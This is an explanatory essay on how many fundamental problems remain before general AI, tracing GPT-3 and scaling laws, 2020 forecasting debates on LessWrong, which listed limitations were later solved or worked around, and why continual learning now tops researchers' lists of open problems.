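# How many fundamental problems remain before general AI, and does progress show that few are left?

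## What counts as a fundamental problem, and what would a count of them tell us?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks humans can do, at about human level. People who have looked at the same evidence disagree about how many new ideas are still needed to build it. Some say none are, because present methods will get there with more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering. The writer Gwern argued for this view in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Others think two or three breakthroughs are missing. Still others think most of the inventions lie ahead. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that general intelligence needs insights nobody has yet imagined, and that their timing is very hard to predict. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,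 a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that whether present methods are enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so sharing information does not seem to settle the disagreement.

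People disagree partly because they are counting different things. A fundamental problem is a missing ability that known methods would not supply, even with more effort and money. A breakthrough is a new idea that solves such a problem, or a large part of one. The first definition is hard to apply because it depends on what would happen if somebody spent the extra effort and money, and usually nobody has yet. GPT-3 is the best-known case in which somebody did.

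### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, with the single task of predicting the next token. This first stage of training is called pretraining.

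The trained model drew attention because it could do new tasks from examples in the prompt. A user could supply some, typically 10 to 100, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. In this way it translated sentences, answered trivia questions, unscrambled words and did sums, though nobody had trained it specifically for any of these. Brown and colleagues present it as a fairly straightforward enlargement of their previous model, GPT-2, with more parameters, more data and longer training. Researchers use "scaling" to mean increasing computation, data and model size while keeping essentially the same method.

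A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured what scaling buys. Their yardstick was the loss, a measure of prediction error. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a power law as the computation spent on training, *C*, goes up:

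$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *C_c* is a constant fitted to the data, and the formula assumes that the trainer divides the computation well between a bigger model and more text. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the amount of data (0.095). The exponents are small, so ten times the computation multiplies the loss by only 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computation. Still, Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held steady over eight orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 extended it by two more with only a slight departure.

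The formula cannot hold for ever, since it heads towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. A common later version therefore adds a floor, L∞, below which the loss will not go:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating this as a local fit to experiments, because different set-ups produce different slopes.

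We can't reliably predict from a lower loss what a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over everything in the text, and any particular skill, such as three-digit subtraction, contributes almost nothing to it. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, and the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Their abilities didn't improve as evenly. The second largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got three-digit sums right less than 10 per cent of the time, while the largest scored 80 per cent on three-digit addition and 94 per cent on subtraction. None of the eight could restore a word that had been spelled backwards, perhaps because the models received text in chunks averaging about 0.7 of a word and had to infer the letters in each chunk. In an essay enthusiastic about scaling, Gwern asked how to predict which abilities will emerge and when, but had no answer.

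*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Some of that irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests, since one task that behaved erratically in the first study followed a clean law in another. Better measurement may remove more of it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the more encouraging result that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even where nobody could have predicted those abilities in advance. Loss may well determine what a model can do, but we still lack a general way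 to predict a model's abilities from its loss.

In 2020, someone who had seen only the 13-billion-parameter model could reasonably have listed three-digit arithmetic as a missing ability. Counting it as a fundamental problem would have been a mistake, but they could not have known that from the loss curve.

### Abilities, benchmarks, ideas and engineering

Lists of what AI lacks tend to mix four kinds of item: things a person can do and the system can't, such as recalling last week's conversation; benchmarks the system fails; ideas nobody has had yet; and unfinished engineering tasks.

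Benchmarks are the easiest problems to count, but probably the worst guide to how many fundamental problems remain. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and the number of benchmarks depends on how many tests people write. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish solving a dataset from solving the task it stands for, and usually treat the first as necessary but not sufficient for the second. Roitblat goes further and argues that a right answer never reveals how the system got it, since a pupil who passes a test may know the subject or may have seen the answer key. He's right that a correct answer doesn't logically prove how it was reached, but success on fresh and varied problems does make the answer-key explanation less likely. Failure is ambiguous too. GPT-3's trouble with reversed words may have had more to do with how its text was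 split into tokens than with any deep inability to reverse a sequence.

Missing abilities don't correspond one-to-one with missing ideas, because a single idea can supply many abilities. Roitblat gives the example of backpropagation, which trains networks of many layers by adjusting each parameter according to its share of the error. Researchers already knew that such networks could solve a class of problems that single-layer networks could not, but they had no way to train them before backpropagation. His other example is a puzzle about a checkerboard with two opposite corners, both red, removed. The question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements takes a very long time, but every domino covers one red square and one black, and the board now has 30 red and 32 black, so it can't be done. The same reasoning works for larger boards, so one idea could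 settle a list of such puzzles of any length.

Engineering tasks are jobs that people already know how to do, given time and money. One example is enlarging a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens. Hendrycks and colleagues list a small context window among the weaknesses that kept the later GPT-4 from reading long documents, and report that GPT-5, from 2025, had dealt with it. Someone who says that no fundamental problems remain can consistently believe that thousands of engineering tasks do. Their count of zero may therefore be compatible with someone else's list of forty things AI can't do.

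### One problem of memory, or twenty-five

A critic who says that language models lack memory could be describing one problem or four: storing new experience in a lasting form, retrieving it accurately, updating it when the facts change, and forgetting what is useless without losing what is useful. A system can do one of these without doing the others. If it saves a transcript of every conversation, it has storage of a kind, but it may still fail to find the line it needs, or it may keep giving an address that its user left two years ago.

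Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory differently again. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, to split cognition into ten broad abilities worth ten points each. Three of these are working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. The three divide into nine narrower abilities, and those into 25 still narrower ones, such as remembering the gist of a film and keeping to a user's stated preferences. GPT-5 scored 4 for working memory, 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval. Storage covers nine of the 25 narrowest abilities, so the critic could report that the same machine lacks one ability or nine, depending on how finely memory is divided.

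The most useful way to divide the problems would be by their solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term storage might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters from experience. If one such module supplied all nine storage abilities, storage would turn out to have been one problem. If it worked for stories but not for procedures, there would have been at least two. We can apply this test only after someone has built a solution.

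Memory may also not be a fundamental problem at all. Developers already compensate for the lack of storage by giving models very long context windows, and for unreliable recall by attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the gap. Long contexts are expensive and, in their view, fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Anyone who expects the workarounds to keep improving will consider memory an engineering problem. The disagreement is about how far a known method can be extended, so drawing up the list more carefully won't resolve it.

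### Number, difficulty and dependence

Even if everyone agreed on a list of fundamental problems, we could not tell from their number alone how much work remains before general AI. We would also need to know how hard each problem is and how the problems depend on one another.

We can't tell from a count of the remaining problems how long they will take to solve. For example, if there were three and each would take a research team two years, three teams working in parallel would finish in two years and a single team in six. If one of the three would instead take twenty years, the count would still be three, but three teams would need twenty years and a single team twenty-four. These figures assume that the problems are separable, meaning that solving one does not solve or greatly ease the others. If they share a cause, a single discovery could solve all three. It may also be impossible to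 start useful work on one problem until another is solved.

Dependence also affects how much a partial solution is worth. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the rest are. They say a system that scored 90 per cent on their scale but zero for long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. An ordinary average can hide such a gap. If nine abilities score 100 per cent and one scores zero, the ordinary average is 90 per cent, while the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores multiplied together, is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares models under a range of averaging rules, and notes that in people an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs the whole. Zero is surely too low for a system that can do nine-tenths of what a person can, but 90 per cent is too high if most real work depends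 on the missing tenth.

Roitblat draws a different conclusion from the dependence among problems. He doubts that researchers will reach the necessary insights one by one, and thinks that once they have them all, general intelligence may be only a small step away. If so, the number of remaining problems could stay the same for years and then drop suddenly.

### Which AGI?

The list of fundamental problems also depends on how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

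A system that can't keep a musical beat or mentally rotate a shape falls short of the cognitive definition. It might still meet the charter's economic definition, because the word "most" lets whole occupations drop out. In other respects the charter is stricter, since it requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform people rather than match them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the cognitive definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. Working unsupervised for a month is therefore plainly a requirement of the economic definition, but only arguably of the cognitive one. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills out of the cognitive definition. Much economically valuable work needs hands, but as Sarma and colleagues note, the charter's wording doesn't settle which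 tasks qualify or how many make "most". Whether robotics is a fundamental problem for AGI therefore depends on which definition one uses and how one reads the charter's wording.

Forecasts also depend on how the goal is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Not all of that 69-year gap reflects a difference in what the machines must be able to do, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, and the wording of a question alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

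## What did people think GPT-3 still lacked, and what became of those problems?

Within three months of GPT-3's announcement, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people who worry about AI hold many of their debates, had published posts saying how many breakthroughs they thought were still missing. Their answers ranged from none to several. Some also named specific deficiencies, so we can now check what became of each one.

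### None, two or three, or several

In July 2020, a writer who goes by Orthonormal argued in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* that transformative AI might need no more breakthroughs. Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which differs from AGI and may be easier to achieve. Orthonormal had previously expected one or two more breakthroughs to be necessary, but changed that estimate after comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. The architecture was nearly the same, but the larger model had abilities that the smaller one lacked, as if it had reached a later stage of development simply by growing. To Orthonormal, causal inference (working out what causes what) and planning looked like further stages that a still larger model would reach. If so, "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

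The case for two or three started from a list by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about his book *Human Compatible*, Russell described four kinds of system that nobody yet knew how to build: ones that understand language more than superficially, ones that direct their own thinking towards what is useful, ones that learn cumulatively rather than from scratch each time, and ones that plan over long periods. He considered planning the most important. The Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions, and nobody plans those one by one. People work at dozens of levels of abstraction, from touching the steering wheel to bringing up children, and Russell thought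 machines were mostly unable to create such levels or move between them.

In early 2020, Sammy Martin, who writes about AI risk, was using a version of this list that had "discovering new action sets" in place of the interview's long-range planning. The two are closely related, because someone has to come up with an action like "drive to work" before anyone can plan with it. Martin added that a similar list made thirty years earlier would have included perception, and one made sixty years earlier would have included efficient logical reasoning.

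Martin turned the list into a count that August, in *Forecasting Thread* (2020), where LessWrong users posted their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive. He credited GPT-3 with partial progress on language, a little on cumulative learning, and nearly none on managing its own thinking or finding new actions. He estimated that if a later GPT became as good as a person with text, "2 (maybe 3?)" breakthroughs would remain. He said he was assuming that the problems were separable, so that a larger GPT wouldn't automatically learn to plan, and he expected the other problems to be about as hard as language had been. He also required AGI to be an agent that plans towards goals, so a collection of AI services that did most economically useful work wouldn't count.

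Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster in the thread, objected that other trends pointed to a much earlier date. He extrapolated from computing power and model size to a GPT-5 within three years that would be a thousand times bigger than GPT-3 and human-level at almost all text-based tasks. GPT-5 took five years to arrive. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 39 per cent, while Martin put it at 5 per cent. Someone proposed a bet at odds halfway between the two, but Kokotajlo objected that if he won, he would either not be alive to collect the money or need it much less.

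Ethan Perez, in the same thread, split his forecast between two possibilities. He gave a 25 per cent chance that scaling and combining existing techniques would be enough, and a 75 per cent chance that AGI needed several fundamental breakthroughs, which he considered so hard to time that he spread them evenly over the rest of the century. The 25 per cent came from multiplying three steps:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ (\text{language}) \times \tfrac{2}{3}\ (\text{vision}) \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ (\text{action}) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

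So he thought existing techniques were fairly likely to produce a human-level language model, somewhat less likely to then give it sight, and about as likely as not to then get it to act intelligently, for example by navigating web pages. By AGI he meant a single model that could see, talk, act and reason.

Another contributor to *Forecasting Thread* guessed that "maybe only two" architectural breakthroughs were missing. The first was short-term and long-term memory with lifelong learning. The second was a way for the system to be "always on". GPT-3 took an input, produced an output and stopped, whereas a person can reread a sentence they have written and change it if they dislike it.

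The most detailed list of GPT-3's faults came from a sceptic who posted on LessWrong in 2022, two years after the others. It had six items, in descending order of importance:

1. GPT-3 doesn't care whether what it says is correct, only whether it completes the prompt realistically.
2. It can't choose to spend extra computation on harder prompts.
3. It has no memory outside its current prompt.
4. It can't use external resources, such as a text file for its notes or a calculator.
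5. It can't think except while processing a prompt.
6. It doesn't know that it is a machine learning model.

The sceptic expected people to reply that clever prompts could fix all this, and dismissed such fixes as brittle. The sceptic put the chance of AGI within 50 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it would take more than 500 years at over 25 per cent. AGI here meant that for any job a person can do, some program could do it for 25 dollars an hour or less. One reader predicted that the passage with the list would age very poorly and suggested coming back to it in 2025.

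### The lists in late 2026

The table combines the items from Russell, the forecasting thread and the 2022 sceptic. "Worked around" means systems can now do the task although the underlying limitation remains.

| Problem | State in late 2026 | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Solved for most practical purposes | Scale, then training on human feedback |
| Truthfulness | Better, but very uneven between models | Training on human feedback and checkable answers; nothing decisive |
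| Extra computation on hard questions | Solved | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| Managing its own thinking | Much better | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| Use of external tools | Solved | Training in tool use, plus ordinary software |
| Memory beyond the prompt | Worked around | Longer context, search, memory files |
| Working on without a new prompt | Worked around | Software that feeds the model's output back to it |
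| Knowing that it is a model | Solved in the sense the sceptic meant | Training and standing instructions |
| Long-term planning | Good over a day or so of work, much less certain over months | Reinforcement learning, longer context, tools |
| Learning from experience | Open | Nothing decisive |

Some of these verdicts are easy to defend, but others depend on what the original author would have accepted as a solution. Truthfulness is the hardest to judge.

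### Truthfulness

The sceptic put this at the top of the list, and it was an accurate description of GPT-3. When the most likely continuation of a text is a common mistake, pretraining teaches the model to predict that mistake.

Developers have since added training with other targets. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to score well with the second. One of the sceptic's critics pointed out that OpenAI had already done this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, but admitted that the reward doesn't match the truth perfectly, since people can approve of a false answer. Later training on mathematics and programming is stricter because a computer can check the answer. Neither kind of training gives a model much practice at admitting that it has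 never come across some obscure fact.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures roughly that. Its score is the share of questions a model guessed on instead of declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis put the figure at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

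The firm calls this a "hallucination rate", but a model with a higher rate can give fewer false answers. Suppose one model answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and gives false answers to five of the other ten. Its rate is 50 per cent. A model that answers 40 correctly and gives false answers to nine of the remaining 60 has a rate of only 15 per cent. So the figures show how differently leading models behave when they don't know something, but not which model is wrong most often.

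A range from 4 to 59 per cent would be hard to explain if declining to guess required an idea that nobody has had. Google's developers evidently can get a model to decline most of the time. It is less clear what they may have given up in exchange, because a model that declines readily may also decline questions it would have got right. But the sceptic's complaint was broader. A model that cares about correctness should show it everywhere, including when it reports on its own work, and a quiz about facts can't establish that. Truthfulness now looks more like a matter of training and priorities than a fundamental barrier, but nobody has a method that solves the problem.

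### Thinking longer about hard questions

A model such as GPT-3 does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, roughly two operations for each parameter. With *N* parameters and *T* tokens of output, and ignoring the cost of reading the prompt, the total is about

$$C \approx 2NT$$

For GPT-3 that comes to 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, the same for a nursery rhyme as for a proof. *N* is fixed once training ends, so the model can only do more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. A ten-token answer takes about 3.5 × 10^12 operations. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of working, the total rises about a thousandfold.

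By 2022, people knew that adding "think step by step" to a prompt made models write out their working, and the sceptic's critics pointed this out. The sceptic replied that each token still got a single pass through the network, and asked what happens if some tokens need more thought than others. A model can write its working before it reaches a token that needs more thought, and the pass that produces that token can then draw on all of the working.

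However, the working had to be good, and models that had learned only to imitate text weren't very good at it, partly because people seldom publish their false starts. Models got practice through reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, lets it write many attempts at each, and strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way. On that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12 per cent.

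The Chinese company DeepSeek then published an especially simple version of the method. It rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for using the required format, without giving it human examples of good reasoning to copy. The model's score on the same competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. As training went on, its working also got longer, and it began to check its steps and abandon approaches that weren't working.

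Russell had asked for systems that direct their own thinking toward what is useful. The behavior DeepSeek saw is at least a good part of that. In 2020, Martin had rated progress on this near zero and had no idea what would supply it. Developers made this progress by applying an old training method to a model that could already read and write.

### Tools, notes and loops

While arguing with the critics, the sceptic gave an unusually clear example of something GPT-3's descendants couldn't do: run some code, get an error, look it up on Google and adjust the code. The sceptic saw no obvious way to fit this workflow into a system that makes one pass per token.

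Coding agents now routinely run commands and respond to the results, though they still make one pass per token. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and an ordinary program runs it and adds the result, including any error message, to the model's context. The model then continues writing from there. Training on many such episodes makes it better at choosing commands and reading the results. Nobody had to redesign the network to allow this, so the problem had been misdiagnosed.

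The same loop provides most of what the contributor to *Forecasting Thread* meant by "always on". An agent sees the result of what it has just done and can revise it, for hours if necessary. The model still computes nothing between calls, as the sceptic wrote, but that matters less than it seemed to because software can keep making calls. The contributor had listed being always on and lifelong memory as two architectural breakthroughs. Lifelong memory is still missing, but the loop needed some fairly ordinary software and a lot of training.

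Memory beyond the prompt has improved in two ways. Prompts can now be much longer, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or a million or more for some models. Agents can also summarise their work when their context fills up and continue from the summary, and they can keep notes in files for later sessions. In 2022, a critic suggested that InstructGPT could summarise information for itself. The sceptic called that an ugly hack for something that should be solved in the architecture, and said such a clunky approach would never be the answer to AGI because the right answers to hard mathematical problems are elegant.

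Summaries and notes are clunky, but they let agents carry on with jobs far longer than any context window, so clunkiness has been a poor reason to dismiss a method so far. The sceptic's better argument was that a summary in English can't preserve everything the model had computed. Reading one's own notes isn't the same as having learned something, and Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar judgement when they gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term storage.

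### Planning

The 2020 positions differ most on planning. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those tasks require dividing a job into parts, noticing when a part has failed and changing course, and GPT-3 could do hardly any of this.

Martin and Kokotajlo once argued about whether you would get a capable agent by building a tree search, which explores branching sequences of possible moves, around a hypothetical GPT-6 that understood language as well as a person. Martin expected "incredibly dumb agentive behaviour". Tree search suits Go because the legal moves are few and known in advance. In the real world the possible actions are continuous and keep changing, and a plan for the coming decades might run to millions of steps. Kokotajlo thought the combination would probably be a capable agent. If it wasn't, he thought it might be fairly easy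 to retrain the text predictor as one.

Developers mostly relied on retraining. Martin's point about Go mattered less than he expected, because a language model doesn't have to consider every possible action. It can propose a few sensible ones in words, which already describe actions at many levels of abstraction. "Find out why the test fails" is the kind of high-level action that Russell thought machines would have to invent for themselves, and a model can learn thousands of them from human-written text.

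This makes it hard to say whether anyone has solved the problem of discovering new actions. Agents do write small programs and then use them as tools, which is a modest form of discovery, but they mostly use a hierarchy of actions that people had already worked out and named. That may be enough for any job that people have described in detail. It's less clear that it's enough for a job whose useful steps nobody knows yet, or for a plan that takes years, and the software tasks don't test either of these.

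### Learning from experience

Russell's cumulative learning involves two abilities, and progress on them has differed. One is using what you already know to learn something new quickly. Pretrained models are good at that. GPT-3 showed an early sign of it by picking up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which is presumably why Martin gave it some credit.

The other problem, retaining what is learned, has hardly changed since 2020. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so anything it works out in use is lost unless it is recorded. To build lasting new knowledge into the model, people have to collect data and train it again. Memory files help an agent remember a fact or an instruction, but they are much less useful for a skill, which people acquire by practice and often can't put into words.

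### How well the counts held up

Orthonormal's count has proved more accurate than the reasoning behind it. In 2020, "GPT-6" meant a much larger version of GPT-3 with the same architecture and training method. The GPT-6 models of 2026 were also trained with reinforcement learning and other methods that GPT-3 never had, so they don't test the prediction, regardless of their abilities. Version numbers were a poor measure anyway, and Martin's rough timetable had GPT-8 arriving by 2025.

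The jump in planning and reasoning came after developers changed the training, which suggests that these were not stages a larger model would reach by itself. Whether it also counts against "zero breakthroughs" depends on whether reinforcement learning on reasoning was a breakthrough. Somebody could fairly call it one, since getting it to work on language models took years. But reinforcement learning was already an established method, and Perez had mentioned it in 2020 as a way of giving a language model the ability to act, warning that it "could take a while to get to work". If people could name the method in advance and it then needed mostly effort and money, the missing ability wasn't a fundamental problem in the sense used here. Scaling and combining existing techniques, as Perez put it, describes the past six years better than scaling alone does. He was too cautious about vision, for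 which he allowed a median of four years after human-level language. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, could already take images as input.

Some evidence supports Martin's assumption that the problems were separable. Making text predictors larger did not produce much planning ability, and GPT-4o, without the extra training, scored only 12 per cent on the mathematics competition. Planning has since arrived without lasting learning, so at least those two problems have proved separable.

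However, managing one's own thinking, using tools and planning all improved together under the same kind of training, which suggests they were less separate than the list implied. That training also depended on pretraining. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct attempts if the model sometimes makes them, and DeepSeek's model got about 16 per cent of its answers right at the start. Progress on language therefore made planning much easier. Martin was wrong to treat the two as separable and to think planning was as hard as language. But he had allowed for this in *Forecasting Thread*, where he wrote that if GPT did keep scaling, the other breakthroughs might need few further discoveries and might come relatively soon, within deep learning.

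To describe an older disagreement, Martin imagined a system with good perception, language, cumulative learning and discovery of new actions, but a poor ability to manage its own thinking. As he understood them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would expect such a system to be reasonably capable, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, would expect it to be much less so. Current systems have a different gap, in lasting learning, but are still very capable. That favours Christiano's side, at least for this gap.

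The 2022 sceptic was right that GPT-3 needed more than a little tweaking, and developers then spent years working on the problems on the list. But the sceptic's forecast that solving them would take "years/decades/centuries" was badly off. Within four years, developers had solved or worked around five of the six problems and made real progress on the sixth, truthfulness.

The sceptic's mistake came partly from comparing the creation of AGI to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on the grounds that nobody knew how much work was left in either case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Probably nobody in 2022 could have predicted the date, so the comparison was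 reasonable. But if nobody knows how much work is left, there's no more reason to be confident of a long wait than of a short one, as a commenter said at the time.

The sceptic also warned that a program with none of the six flaws might still lack something nobody had thought to list, and none of this progress addresses that possibility. One forecaster in *Forecasting Thread*, whose median date was 2079, raised two such concerns, which appear on neither Russell's list nor the sceptic's. The first was how much work it takes to get from an expensive, impressive demonstration to real economic performance. The second, added in a later update, was the difficulty of making AI reliable.

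## Which problems do researchers say remain now?

Reliability is now a common entry on lists of what AI lacks, though hardly anyone listed it in 2020. The most common entry is continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience during use and retain it without losing earlier knowledge. Developers have made less progress on continual learning than on any other problem named in 2020.

### Four recent lists

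In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an interview from January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He named continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what matters, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He also called world models essential. These are internal representations that let a system predict what will happen, including after its own actions. He listed five deficiencies but only one or two breakthroughs, so he presumably expects one idea to fix several of them, or ordinary work to fix some. He allowed that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but he thought it more likely that new breakthroughs would be needed.

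In April, Hassabis named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In October he told a summit in Dublin that outside mathematics AI still needs "real-world loops" of hypothesis and experiment, according to Cybernews's *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*. He says AGI must have physical skill and every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art. In January he thought this was five to ten years away. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

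A sceptic who considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years gives a much more pessimistic list of six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The sceptic says language models have made no progress on any of them.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) draws on how children learn to describe two kinds of learning. System A learns from observation, as an infant does when picking up the sounds of its native language, or a language model does when learning to predict text. It scales well, but it can't choose what data it needs next and has trouble telling correlation from causation. System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. It can find new solutions but needs a great many attempts. At present, engineers choose the data and decide when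 to switch from one kind of training to the other. The paper proposes a third component, System M, to make those decisions while the AI is running.

They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale. They suggest copying evolution. Simulated agents would learn during their lifetimes, and an outer process would keep adjusting System M so that later agents learn better. The Indian Express, in *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, describes this as optimisation over millions of simulated lifetimes, which would take a great deal of computation.

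Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists seven "open problems that precede AGI". He thinks most of them are forms of one problem, the inability to adapt without human help. The table compares his list with the others.

| Problem | Hassabis | The sceptic | Dupoux and colleagues | Kriuk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory and efficient context | Yes | No | No | No |
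| World models, learning from video | Yes | Yes | Yes, within System A | No |
| Long-term or hierarchical planning | Yes | Yes | Partly, within System B | No |
| Sample efficiency | No | Yes | Yes, as a weakness of System B | Yes |
| Generalising to unfamiliar situations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability or consistency | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: knowing what it doesn't know |
| Reasoning | Yes | No | No | Yes: combining known concepts in new ways |
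| Directing its own learning | No | No | Yes, System M | Yes |
| Working out what people want from vague instructions | No | No | No | Yes |

Only continual learning is on all four lists.

### Why models stop learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives a general formula for a system that learns as it goes:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *s* for what the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns it into changes. A continual learner should get better at later tasks while keeping its useful earlier abilities. In today's agents, *θ* normally stays fixed after release, so everything they learn has to be stored in *s*.

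The obvious remedy is to keep training the parameters, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. The best setting for the old task is 1. If developers train only on the new task, *w* moves to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4. If they train on both together, *w* settles at 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real model has billions of parameters and can often find settings that suit both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't favor those settings, because it doesn't measure error on the old task.

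Researchers described this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 and have since found several partial remedies. They can mix old examples into the new training data or penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. They can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that LoRA works for small updates but can't handle large changes in skill. Google's Titans design goes further by adding a small memory module that adjusts its own parameters when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed.

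Developers also have a reason to keep a model's parameters fixed. If the model learned from every conversation, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training. A method for continual learning would therefore have to select which experience the model learns from, as well as prevent forgetting.

Long prompts and memory files work around part of the problem, because a model can use new information in its prompt straight away. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes a test of this ability, in which the model has to reason with material it can't have seen in training, such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. But the agent still has to save whatever it learns this way as notes.

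### What the tests have found

A good test of learning has to separate it from memory and from general ability. In *AGENTCL* (2026), Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues object that most existing tests check whether an agent can retrieve something from a long conversation or document. Their test gives agents controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, and checks whether they build up reusable experience and whether irrelevant experience gets in the way. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that do machine-learning research, and measures how earlier projects change where they start on later ones, what they try and how well they finish.

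The clearest measurement comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which contains sequences of related problems in six fields. Each sequence has a hidden pattern for agents to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

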